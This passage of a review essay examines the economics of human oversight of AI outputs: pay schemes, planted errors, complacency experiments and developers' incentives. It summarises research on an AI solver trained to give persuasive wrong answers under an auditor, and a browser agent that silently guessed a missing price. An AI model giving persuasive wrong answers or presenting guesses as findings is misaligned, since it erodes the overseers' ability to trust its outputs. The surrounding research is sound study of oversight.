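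Now suppose AI lowers the cost of careful work to 2.8 and of casual work to 1. The gap between them has widened to 1.8, so the wage needed for careful work rises to 9. Before, the firm earned 16 from careful work and would have earned 14.8 from casual work. Now it would earn 12 from careful work and 15.8 from casual work, so it switches to casual work. Both the firm and the employee are worse off, even though the work has become easier. The firm's profit falls from 16 to 15.8, and the employee's net gain falls from 2 to zero.

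If AI also made casual work more reliable, the wage needed for careful work would rise further, because that wage is the cost gap divided by the chance that casual work fails. If casual work were good 98% of the time, the gap of 1.8 would require a wage of 90. Yin and colleagues find the same factor of 1/(1 − a).

Bastani and Cachon's remedy is specialisation. Organisations do better if the AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to check. In the earlier example of a machine that errs in 10% of cases, suppose all the faults occur in a fifth of the cases, which the checker can recognise in advance. Half the outputs in that group are faulty, so a bonus of 1 is enough to sustain an effort of 0.5, and the other outputs can go unchecked. The checker still catches as many faults as before, but average pay across all outputs falls from 4.75 to 0.15.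 The saving depends on whether people can tell which cases are risky, which is hardest when failures are rare and follow no visible pattern.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy for machines whose faults are unpredictable. The employer puts known faults into a small share of outputs and pays the checker a bonus for each one corrected. A checker who copies the machine's answer never earns this bonus, however accurate the machine is.

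Ordinary test questions with known answers do not have this effect. The machine answers most of them correctly, so a checker can pass most of the tests by accepting every answer. The faults must be ones the checker can find only by checking.

Let ρ be the share of outputs with a planted fault, r the bonus for correcting one, and u(r) the value of that bonus to the checker. The checker's best effort satisfies

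ρ × u(r) × m′(e) = c′(e)

where m′(e) is the increase in the catch rate from another unit of effort, and c′(e) is what that unit costs the checker. The machine's accuracy does not appear in the condition. The chance that an output contains a fault worth finding is now ρ, which the employer controls, instead of 1 − a.

With the same cost of effort as before and a checker who cares only about average earnings, the condition becomes e = ρr. If 5% of outputs contain a planted fault (ρ = 0.05) and each correction earns 10 (r = 10), the checker chooses an effort of 0.5. They correct half of the planted faults, so the bonus costs the employer an average of 0.25 per output. That cost is the same whether the machine's error rate is 10% or 1%, whereas paying for correct answers cost 4.75 at 10% and 49.75 at 1%.

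The employer also has to create the faults and pay people to check outputs whose answers it already knows. It can reduce both expenses by planting fewer faults, but a share of 1% would require a bonus of 50. A large, rare bonus is a weaker incentive for risk-averse people, and the function u(r) allows for risk aversion.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on real datasets with simulated checkers. They combined planted errors with a rule for choosing which cases people should label. For the same precision, their method cost about 80% less than the alternatives when estimating how many Americans approved of the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election, and about 70% less on protein data. The simulated checkers followed the model's own rule for choosing effort, so these results are weak evidence of how actual people would respond.

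### What planted errors require

The employer needs cases for which it knows the right answer. It can insert mistakes into correct outputs, or reuse past outputs in which someone found and corrected a real mistake. Inserted mistakes are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may not resemble the machine's own. Past mistakes are more realistic but limited in number.

Checkers must also be unable to recognise a planted fault without checking the output, or they will collect the bonuses and ignore all other outputs. Partial recognition is less damaging, because a checker's effort on an ordinary output depends on how likely they think it is to contain a planted fault. If they put this chance at 4% instead of 5%, effort in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they are certain an output is ordinary, they don't check it at all.

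Yin and colleagues prefer past mistakes because nothing about them shows that they were planted. But a collection of past mistakes contains only those that somebody noticed, so checkers who practise on it may become good at catching the kinds of mistake people already catch while still missing subtler ones. A new version of the machine may also make different mistakes, so the employer would have to keep updating the collection.

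The bonus could also make people too suspicious, because it rewards them for correcting planted faults but takes nothing away when they wrongly change a sound output. *When Thinking Pays Off* found that bonuses aimed at cases where human effort is worthwhile improved the joint performance of people and AI, but could also lead people to rely less on the AI where it was clearly better. People also completed fewer tasks. An employer could counter the excess suspicion by also paying checkers for leaving sound outputs alone, although that would bring back some of the reward for doing nothing.

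Planting faults suits data labelling better than live decisions, because an employer can discard any label that still contains a planted fault. A hospital that planted a false diagnosis would need a reliable way to intercept it before anyone treated the patient.

### Abrupt changes in who checks

The pay models assume that the person always starts from the machine's output. But many workers can also do the task themselves, and may stop doing so if the machine improves. Huang and colleagues model a worker who can do a case by hand or give it to the machine and either accept or verify the result, and who can switch suddenly between these options.

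In their illustration, the worker is right 75% of the time when working alone, and a right decision is worth 14 more to them than a wrong one. Take a worker for whom doing a case by hand costs 1. Verifying costs e and catches faults at a rate of

m(e) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αe)

where α is again the worker's ability to verify. A worker who finds a fault redoes the case by hand. The table compares a weak checker, with an ability of 0.1, and a strong one, with an ability of 0.5. Huang and colleagues use a machine with an accuracy of 65%, and the other rows follow from the same formulas.

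| Machine accuracy | What the weak checker does | Weak checker's right decisions | Strong checker's catch rate | Strong checker's right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Works by hand | 75% | 45% | 76.9% |
| 68% | Accepts the output unchecked | 68% | 43% | 78.2% |
| 80% | Accepts the output unchecked | 80% | 27% | 84.1% |
| 90% | Accepts the output unchecked | 90% | 0% | 90% |

The strong checker puts less effort into checking as the machine becomes more accurate, and stops checking when its accuracy reaches about 89.5%. Their decisions still keep improving, because the machine's added accuracy outweighs the loss of checking.

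The weak checker changes behaviour all at once. When the machine is 67% accurate, accepting its output would save them 1 in effort but lose them 14 × 0.08 = 1.12 through worse decisions, so they work by hand. At 68%, the loss falls to 0.98 and they hand over every case. A one-point improvement in the machine therefore reduces their share of right decisions by seven points, and the machine has to reach 75% before the employer is as well off as before. The checker gains slightly, but the employer loses because it has more at stake in each decision.

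Small differences in ability can have the same effect. With the 65% machine, a worker with an ability of 0.35 does every case by hand and is right 75% of the time. A worker with an ability of 0.36 hands over every case and verifies with an effort of about 0.76, which catches 35% of faults and gives the right answer in 74.3% of cases. A little training in verification would therefore make the first worker less accurate, though more training would eventually make them more accurate than before.

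The jump occurs because the worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of cases they hand over. If handing over one case is worthwhile, so is handing over all of them. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises more than proportionally with this share, some workers hand over only some of their cases and the change is more gradual. An employer with many different workers would also see a more gradual change overall, as a developer with many different physicians does. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds a similar jump in a different model. In one of its cases, people work at full effort until the AI's reliability reaches a threshold, then suddenly reduce their effort, and productivity falls.

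Mistaken beliefs about the machine's accuracy change these thresholds. A weak checker who thinks the 65%-accurate machine is 68% accurate will hand over every case and be right 65% of the time, ten percentage points less often than if they decided the cases by hand.

Huang and colleagues show how an employer could estimate a worker's position from records, using data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician alone matched the expert diagnoses in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with AI in 39.5%. If the clinician handed over every case and caught a share m of the AI's faults, the rate with AI would be

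0.368 + (1 − 0.368) × m × 0.447

Setting this equal to 0.395 gives a catch rate of about 9%. The researchers present this as a demonstration of the method, and the estimate is too fragile to use for anything else. The clinician with AI was right in 15 cases and the AI alone in 14, so the estimate depends on a single X-ray case.

An employer that can observe verification, for example through workflow records, can also pay for it directly. Huang and colleagues consider a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort. With the 90% machine, the strong checker would start verifying again but would catch only about 8% of faults. The weak checker would still accept the 68% machine's output unchecked, because even with the reward, the effort of verifying would outweigh the benefit to them.

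## What experiments and field evidence show

The models predict that people check less carefully when the machine is more accurate. Researchers have tested this on recruiters, fact-checkers, programmers and quality inspectors. In most of the experiments people took less care, but the results differ on whether this cancels the benefit of a more accurate machine.

### Recruiters with a better or a worse adviser

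In an early test reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for candidates whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes test scores, so the right decision was known for each one.

The experiment randomly assigned recruiters to four groups. Three groups had an AI that was right in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases, and the fourth had no AI. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it on eight applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table covers the 32 applications after the practice, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, and adjusts for differences between recruiters. The score runs from 1 to 10 and is higher when people are confident in their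 right answers and doubtful of their wrong ones.

| Accuracy of the AI | Advice followed | Right decisions | Score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.1 | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.4 | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.2 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, but this gap could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap in scores is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The only clear difference is that recruiters with the better AI spent 38% less time on each application, though they opened about as many sections of it.

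Dell'Acqua concludes that a good AI lets people pay less attention, and that a worse one can produce better joint decisions. The figures only partly support this. Recruiters spent about as much time with the 85% accurate AI as with no AI, but about 50% more with the 75% accurate one. The model of Athey and colleagues cannot produce that increase, because in it a machine can only reduce human effort. Research on pairs of human inspectors comes closer. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that, in earlier studies, people who checked work after a moderately reliable partner did not reduce their effort, and that a poor partner can even make people work harder to compensate.

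The recruiters with the 85% AI also weren't following it blindly. If they had been, they would have been right about 85% of the time, but they were right 74% of the time. They overruled the AI in about 26 of every 100 applications, and the averages in the table imply that it had been right in about 18 of those and wrong in about 8. The recruiters also made about 26 wrong decisions per 100 applications, of which roughly 18 came from rejecting good advice and only 7 or so from missing a fault. These figures are rough, and the same arithmetic implies that recruiters caught 95% of the weaker AI's faults, which is hard to believe. More attention would have helped these recruiters only if it had also made them better at telling sound advice from faulty advice.

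### Fact-checkers and the cases worth giving them

A much larger experiment found a loss of effort, but one too small to matter much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had about 3,500 Americans judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The economists adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

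In the first stage of the experiment, participants judged whether statements were true after seeing the probability the AI gave each one. An AI that decides alone is right half the time when it gives a statement a 50% chance of being true, and 90% of the time when it gives a 90% or a 10% chance. People who saw a probability of 50% were right 62% of the time. Participants were more accurate than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, where the AI was more confident, they did worse than if they had agreed with it.

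The resulting rule is that the AI decides alone when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and people decide the remaining cases after seeing the AI's probability. The same measurements can also predict how well other arrangements would work, if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Agarwal and colleagues predicted the results of five arrangements and then tested them all on new participants.

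| Who decides | What people learn from the AI | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in every case | Nothing | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, in every case | One of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People, in every case | Its exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Nothing about the individual case | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Its exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

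No prediction was off by more than 1.6 percentage points. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people. This is a mild form of the problem with the product formula for residual error, which treats the machine's errors and the checker's errors as unrelated.

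Seeing the AI's probability reduced effort. People spent 44.6 seconds on each statement instead of 48.3, and consulted outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. They saved about seven seconds when the AI gave a probability above 75%, but only one second when it was between 25% and 75%. Even so, their accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. The economists estimate that the loss of effort made people's own judgement worse by only about 0.1 percentage points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero. The loss was larger, 2.7 points, for statements that the AI rated as probably false.

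Athey and colleagues showed that an imperfect machine can be worse than none if people reduce their own effort enough in response to it. In this experiment, participants' effort responded only weakly to the AI, so hiding its assessment or making it vaguer brought no benefit. Participants also had less accuracy to lose by reducing their effort than the highly motivated person in that model, because they were right only about two-thirds of the time on their own.

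People did worse than the AI on confident cases mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. Professionals may differ, since radiologists in an earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight.

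Once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI rather than having both work on the same one.

### How a better model changes the division

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues later asked what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced it. They ran the new model on 5,000 of the statements and assumed that people would respond to its probabilities exactly as they had to GPT-4o's.

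| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having a person decide every case was slightly more accurate than using the older model alone, but with the newer model it would lower accuracy by more than three percentage points. The best rule for the newer model would still send people about one case in seven, but this would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, because it makes little difference who decides most of those cases.

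This is a calculation, and people might respond differently to an AI they knew to be more accurate. The new model's real accuracy is also probably higher than 86.4%. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which it disagreed with the answer key and found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12.

The rule leaves unchecked every case where the machine is confident, so confident mistakes always get through, which matters more in medicine than in fact-checking. Skipping those cases was right for these participants, who would have made more mistakes than they corrected. It could be worth having specialists who reject fewer correct outputs check some of them, especially where missing a mistake does far more harm than a false alarm. The rule also depends on the machine's stated confidence matching how often it is right.

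### People who check an agent's work

People who use AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, have to judge finished work that they did not follow closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a defect that an automatic test reported, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the test missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

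Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in 23 cases they made only a generic check, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

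Even a well-chosen test didn't always lead participants to fix the defect. In 35 cases they produced evidence of it, but in five of those they didn't recognise the defect, and in another four they recognised it but failed to fix it.

Both skill and effort seem to have mattered. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

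After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did not check more often, but they chose better tests and understood the results better. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, users asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six of those, the agent had not found the child's ticket price and had estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

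The researchers then designed an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and links each one to the evidence. In the third study, users judged finished work in which half the answers were wrong. They took 230 seconds to reject a faulty answer with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with an ordinary record of the agent's steps. Their judgements were right 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary record, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a study. But when users wrongly accepted a faulty answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

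The interface made checking take less effort but did not clearly make each check more likely to catch an error. It could still reduce the errors that remain if it led more people to check. But users who become more confident in their mistaken approvals have less reason to check again.

Peer review provides a rough comparison from outside the laboratory. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an analysis of papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences. About one in twenty contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Looking up a reference is among the easiest checks a reviewer can make, but the reviewers of these papers looked up only some of the references or none. The analysis doesn't show how many such papers reviewers caught, so it can't provide a catch rate.

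### Inspecting after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) is the closest of these studies to the situation in the models, because people searched for faults that a usually reliable machine had missed. In the experiment, 42 students spent about 90 minutes looking for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The marks came from a script that made no errors on the first 240 boards and then missed five of the last 24 defects.

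Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects (about 85%), while students working after the robot found 3.3 (about 66%). The two groups showed no visible difference in effort. The pictures were blurred except in a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each board a person had looked at and for how long. Both groups uncovered about 90% of the boards' area and took the same time, and both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the result.

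Cymek and colleagues infer that the students who checked after the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what they saw. An employer who monitored their time or movements would have noticed nothing wrong. This is a problem for any scheme that pays for observable checking, including the per-unit reward for verification that Huang and colleagues consider.

The robot still improved the overall result. Assuming nobody removed its correct marks, the robot and student together found about 22 of the last 24 defects, or 93%, whereas students working alone found about 80% over the whole session. The loss of attention led students to miss about one more defect in 24, which was less than the robot contributed.

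### Why people miss rare faults

Naito summarises earlier research which found that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. A more accurate machine can therefore lower the share of errors its users catch, even if they remain just as skilled.

One reason people can catch a smaller share of faults when a system is more accurate is that a warning sign is weaker evidence of a fault when faults are rare. Suppose a physician notices an odd detail in 80% of faulty recommendations and 10% of sound ones. If the system errs in 10% of cases, 80 faulty and 90 sound recommendations out of 1,000 contain such a detail, so 47% of the recommendations with an odd detail are faulty. If the system errs in 1% of cases, the numbers are 8 and 99, and only 7% are faulty. If following up costs $200 and a missed fault costs $1,000, the physician should follow up on odd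 details in the first case but not in the second. The share of faults caught then falls from 80% to zero, even though the physician is just as good at noticing odd details.

Rare faults also give people little practice and little to keep them alert. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If alertness does fade that fast, people using a machine that fails once a month will almost never be expecting the failure.

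Most of these experiments contained far more faults than a good product would produce. The agent's first attempt was defective in two-thirds of the programming tasks, and half of the answers were wrong in the third browser study. Catch rates may therefore be lower in ordinary use than in these studies. Real consequences could raise them, however, since nobody stood to suffer from a defect in a test program and one participant admitted making less effort for that reason.

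Fading attention can do only limited damage. If checkers catch a share m of faults, a new machine that cuts the error rate by more than that share leaves fewer errors in the final decisions even if everyone stops checking. The new machine has to make more than 39% fewer errors if checkers catch 39% of faults, as in the programming experiment, and more than 80% fewer if they catch 80%. Complacency therefore does little harm where checkers catch few faults, and the danger is greatest where people check well and the machine improves only a little.

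### Saved effort, misplaced trust and limited attention

People may check poorly because they have decided that checking isn't worth the effort, because they wrongly believe the output is sound, or because they look without taking in what they see. The models mostly describe the first of these. The cause matters because more pay or liability should make people less willing to skip a check, but may do little for someone who thinks they have already checked properly.

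Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they deliberately saved effort by checking important work and skimming the rest, and that they checked less when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well. One knew this was bad practice and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. The fact-checkers' behaviour also fits deliberate effort-saving, since they saved most of their time on cases where the AI was confident and a search was least likely to change the answer.

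The programming experiment shows misplaced trust more clearly. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect in the code. One participant said of two sets of tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". This person had made an effort but misjudged what the tests could prove. Learning their results after the first round helped participants catch more defects but barely changed their confidence.

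Experience may not correct such beliefs, because people learn only from the failures they notice and may not know they missed others. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who had experienced a particular agent failure rated it as more noticeable than did those who only considered it plausible. Participants who had experienced the failure without noticing it would have placed themselves in the second group.

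People can also trust an AI too little. The fact-checkers and the recruiters would both have done better by trusting the AI more. The recruiters overruled an almost perfect AI in 15% of cases. Telling either group to be more sceptical would have made its decisions worse.

The circuit-board experiment is the best evidence of limited attention, because students working with the robot spent as much time and covered as much of the boards as those working alone. But it can't entirely rule out the other explanations. Students who had seen the robot mark every defect on 240 boards had good reason to expect it to miss nothing on the next one, and they may have put in less mental effort, which mouse measurements couldn't detect.

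Too little time can have the same effect as too little attention. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. Promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Because the examiners were experienced professionals doing their normal work, the study is stronger evidence about real institutions than a laboratory task would be. However, it concerns the time available for checking, not the accuracy of what the examiners received.

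None of the experiments with recruiters, fact-checkers, programmers or inspectors varied how much people earned for finding a fault, so they show that checking weakens but not how much of the loss better pay could recover.

### What catch rates imply for developers

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the machine and the tasks, so the results do not directly show whether developers spend less on accuracy when their customers get better at checking. They do provide realistic catch rates for the models of developers' incentives.

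De Chiara and colleagues predict that when customers check, a developer that compensates injured third parties has an incentive to improve accuracy proportional to 1 − m, where m is the share of errors customers catch. If customers caught 28% of errors, as the programmers did in the first round, the developer would have 72% of the incentive it would have if nobody checked. If they caught 51%, as the programmers did in the second round, it would have 49%. An improvement of that size among all its customers would therefore reduce the incentive by about a third. This prediction from the model holds only if the developer knows about the improvement and pays for the harm.

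The average also hides large differences between faults. Participants left 25% of the silent defects unfixed in the billing task, but 92% in another task. If both kinds of fault were equally common and harmful, a liable developer would save nearly four times as much compensation by preventing a fault of the second kind as by preventing one of the first. A developer that worries mainly about complaints has more reason to prevent the first kind, because customers complain about the faults they notice.

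To test directly whether better checking by customers leads developers to spend less on accuracy, researchers would need to track a developer's spending after its customers became better at checking for an unrelated reason, such as a course required by a regulator. Comparing products on the market would not be enough. Customers have more reason to check an inaccurate system, so poor accuracy and careful checking would tend to occur together even if developers ignored checking.

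Evidence on how liability affects manufacturers' research is also indirect, because liability changes what an error costs the manufacturer, not how many errors its customers catch. By contrast, a company that employs its own staff to correct its machine's mistakes, like the hospital that builds its own diagnostic system, pays for both accuracy and checking and can choose the cheaper mix. If it dismisses reviewers as the machine improves, that is evidence that accuracy can replace checking, but not that the reviewers had held accuracy back.

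## When better checking raises accuracy

In the models so far, a liable developer whose customers catch a share m of faults keeps only a share 1 − m of its incentive to prevent faults. Each further percentage point of catch rate removes 1% of the remaining incentive if customers caught no faults before, 2% if they caught half, and 5% if they caught 80%. Better checking can still raise accuracy if its other effects more than offset this loss. It could bring in new customers, make faults more costly to the developer's business, or make improvements cheaper.

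### Machines that nobody would use unchecked

A system that is too unreliable to follow blindly and too hard to check has no buyers, so its developer has no reason to improve it. De Chiara and colleagues find that when checking becomes more effective relative to its cost, it encourages adoption, whoever is liable.

In the model, better checking can raise accuracy. In this invented example, an operation is worth 4 to the physician and goes wrong in 30% of patients. A failure does 20 of damage to the physician's reputation and 5 of harm to the patient, and the developer pays for the harm to the patient. A check costs 0.2. Baseline accuracy is 20%, and raising it by x costs 15(1.2x)²/2.

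Without a check, the physician would follow this system's advice only if its accuracy were above 26.3%. A developer that expected unchecked use would stop improving the system at 23.5%, because further improvement would cost more than it saved in compensation. The physician foresees this and doesn't buy the system. If the physician can catch only 10% of faults, checking isn't worth its cost, so the system stays unsold and its accuracy stays at 20%.

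If the physician catches 80% of faults, they will use any system that is more than about 10% accurate. The developer now has a customer and raises accuracy to 20.7%.

| Catch rate | System in use | Accuracy | Joint profit | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 20.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 65% | Yes | 21.2% | 0.00 | 4.1% |
| 80% | Yes | 20.7% | 0.19 | 2.4% |
| 95% | Yes | 20.2% | 0.39 | 0.6% |

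Adoption begins at a catch rate of about 65%. The physician would accept the system for free at a catch rate of about 34% or higher, but at 34% the developer would owe more in compensation than it could charge. Accuracy jumps when sales begin and then declines as checking improves further, as in the earlier examples.

The jump is small because checking good enough to create the market also removes most of the incentive to invest. When checking catches 80% of errors, the developer makes only a fifth of the 3.5-point improvement it would make for a customer who never checked. Most of the gain comes from having a usable system. About 20% of patients have a successful operation they would otherwise have gone without, while 2.4% suffer harm that the safe treatment would have avoided.

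Accuracy rises much more if physicians can see how accurate the system is and are liable for the harm themselves. With the same numbers, raising the catch rate from 10% to 80% then increases accuracy from 20% to 34%, because the developer can charge for the whole improvement. If physicians are liable but can't see accuracy, better checking still creates a market, but accuracy stays at 20%.

A developer with many potential customers can gain more from adoption than the example suggests, because each improvement in accuracy saves compensation on more decisions as use grows. Raising the catch rate from 65% to 80% cuts a liable developer's incentive per decision by 43%, so use would have to grow by more than 75% for the total incentive to rise. Use could plausibly grow that much for a new product that most hospitals have avoided, but not for one that nearly all of them already use.

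### When a caught fault costs the developer business

A customer who catches a fault may complain, demand a refund or switch to a competitor. The developer then loses something over caught faults as well as missed ones. Let C be its loss when a customer catches a fault, and D its loss when a missed fault later comes to light, which happens for a share n of missed faults. Preventing one fault is then worth

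mC + (1 − m)nD

to the developer. This value rises with the catch rate if C is larger than nD. In the model of De Chiara and colleagues, C is zero, so better checking can only reduce it.

Suppose a fault that customers catch costs the developer $500 in lost business, and a missed fault that later comes to light costs $1,500 in lost business and compensation. If only 20% of missed faults come to light, preventing a fault is worth $300 to the developer when nobody checks and $460 when customers catch 80% of faults, so better checking raises the incentive to prevent faults by about half. If every missed fault comes to light, the same checking lowers the value of preventing a fault from $1,500 to $700.

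Better checking is most likely to raise accuracy where harm is hard to trace. A patient who gets worse after a wrong diagnosis may just seem unlucky, so the physician's check may be the only way anyone learns of the error. By contrast, the judge or the opposing lawyer is likely to look up an invented precedent in a court filing.

The size of C depends on how much the customer's future business is worth. In Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, a customer leaves after the first hallucination. If the firm values each period's profit at 95% of the previous period's, a customer with a 20% chance of a hallucination per period is worth 4.2 periods of profit, and one with a 2% chance is worth 14.5. Customers stay longer when accuracy is higher, so losing one over a fault costs the firm more.

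Applying this to customers' checking extends their model, in which the seller does the verifying and the customer notices every hallucination that gets through, so n is 1. Caught faults also may not lose the seller any business. A hospital that has built its work around one system may correct the faults and renew the contract anyway, in which case C is close to zero.

Checking can also show customers how accurate a system is. Suppose a hospital tries two systems on 500 cases each, one with a 10% error rate and the other with 5%. Physicians who catch 80% of errors will find about 40 in the first and 20 in the second, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Physicians who catch 20% will find about 10 and 5, a gap that could easily be luck. Better checkers can identify the more accurate system sooner, and developers can then charge more for accuracy.

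To work out the system's error rate, the hospital also has to know what share of errors its physicians catch, since few caught errors could mean either a good system or careless checking. It can estimate that share by planting errors. If physicians catch 80% of the planted errors and find 20 real ones in 500 cases, the system has made about 25 errors, or 5%. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

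### Penalties for failing an audit

A developer or a training process can also penalise caught faults directly. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models two AI systems, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to have an answer examined. Training has given the solver some reward for answers that are persuasive but wrong. In the basic version, an audit always reveals the truth, so the catch rate equals the audit rate.

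More auditing gives the solver more reason to be right, because a wrong answer is more likely to bring a penalty. But a more reliable solver gives the auditor less reason to audit, as with the physicians in the earlier models. In equilibrium:

- share of right answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)
- audit rate = solver's gain from a persuasive wrong answer / loss from failing an audit

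Suppose a catch earns the auditor 10, a false alarm costs it 2, and each audit costs 4. The solver is right half the time. If better tools reduce the cost of an audit to 1, the solver is right 75% of the time. The audit rate doesn't change, because it depends only on the solver's payoffs. Doubling the solver's loss from failing an audit halves the audit rate but doesn't change accuracy, because the auditor reduces its checking until the solver is again indifferent between right and wrong answers.

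This equilibrium is unstable, so systems that learn gradually may never settle there. The researchers therefore adjusted both systems' rewards throughout training. In an experiment with a small language model that wrote code, this produced up to 52% fewer hallucinations than the best alternative they tried. On a separate programming benchmark, hallucinations were 32% lower than with fixed rewards. The experiment supports the idea that checking can improve a machine when training responds to what the checks find. But the auditor was another AI system, so the researchers could set its incentives at will, and a hospital can't do that with its physicians.

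### Learning from corrections

When a customer corrects a fault, the developer can use the correction to train the next version. If corrections make improvement cheap enough, the developer may improve its system more, even though each improvement saves it less in compensation.

A simple extension of the liability model gives the condition. Suppose customers' corrections reduce the cost of any given improvement to 1/(1 + gm) of what it was, where g measures how useful they are. If costs rise with the square of the improvement, the developer improves accuracy in proportion to

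(1 − m)(1 + gm)

If g is larger than 1, meaning that the first percentage point of catch rate makes improvement more than 1% cheaper, the improvement at first rises with the catch rate, m. It peaks at m = (g − 1)/2g, which is always below 50%. With g = 4, the improvement is 56% larger at a catch rate of 37.5% than with no checking. At 75% it is the same as with no checking, and above 75% it is smaller. Learning can therefore reverse the effect of better checking most easily where customers catch few faults.

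Measured gains from corrections have been modest. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that drafts notes on customers' problems. Support staff edit the notes, and the company uses the edits to retrain the model. On 1,200 conversations, retraining raised the overall score from 0.879 to 0.885, a small but statistically significant gain. Almost all of it came from completeness, which rose from 0.824 to 0.842, so the model left out about a tenth less of what it should have included. Truthfulness was already at 0.995 and hardly changed.

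The company also had to filter the edits, since some reflected only personal taste. Another language model and human reviewers assessed them, and a powerful model rewrote those that fell short, so the edits could be expensive to use even though the company got them for free.

NVIDIA's internal assistant, which serves more than 30,000 employees, shows another limit. Over three months, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, collected 495 answers that users marked as bad. In 26 of them, the system had sent the question to the wrong source. For example, it searched a calendar of public holidays instead of the company's policies to answer a question about vacation days in Canada. The team used what it had learned to train a model about a tenth the size to direct questions. It kept accuracy at 96% and cut response time by 70%.

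Feedback lowered the cost of reaching a given accuracy, and NVIDIA used the saving to make this component faster and cheaper to run. Another developer might do the same. Few users gave feedback, and those who did often left only a thumbs-down, which gives little information about what went wrong. Detailed checking would provide more useful feedback but takes users more effort.

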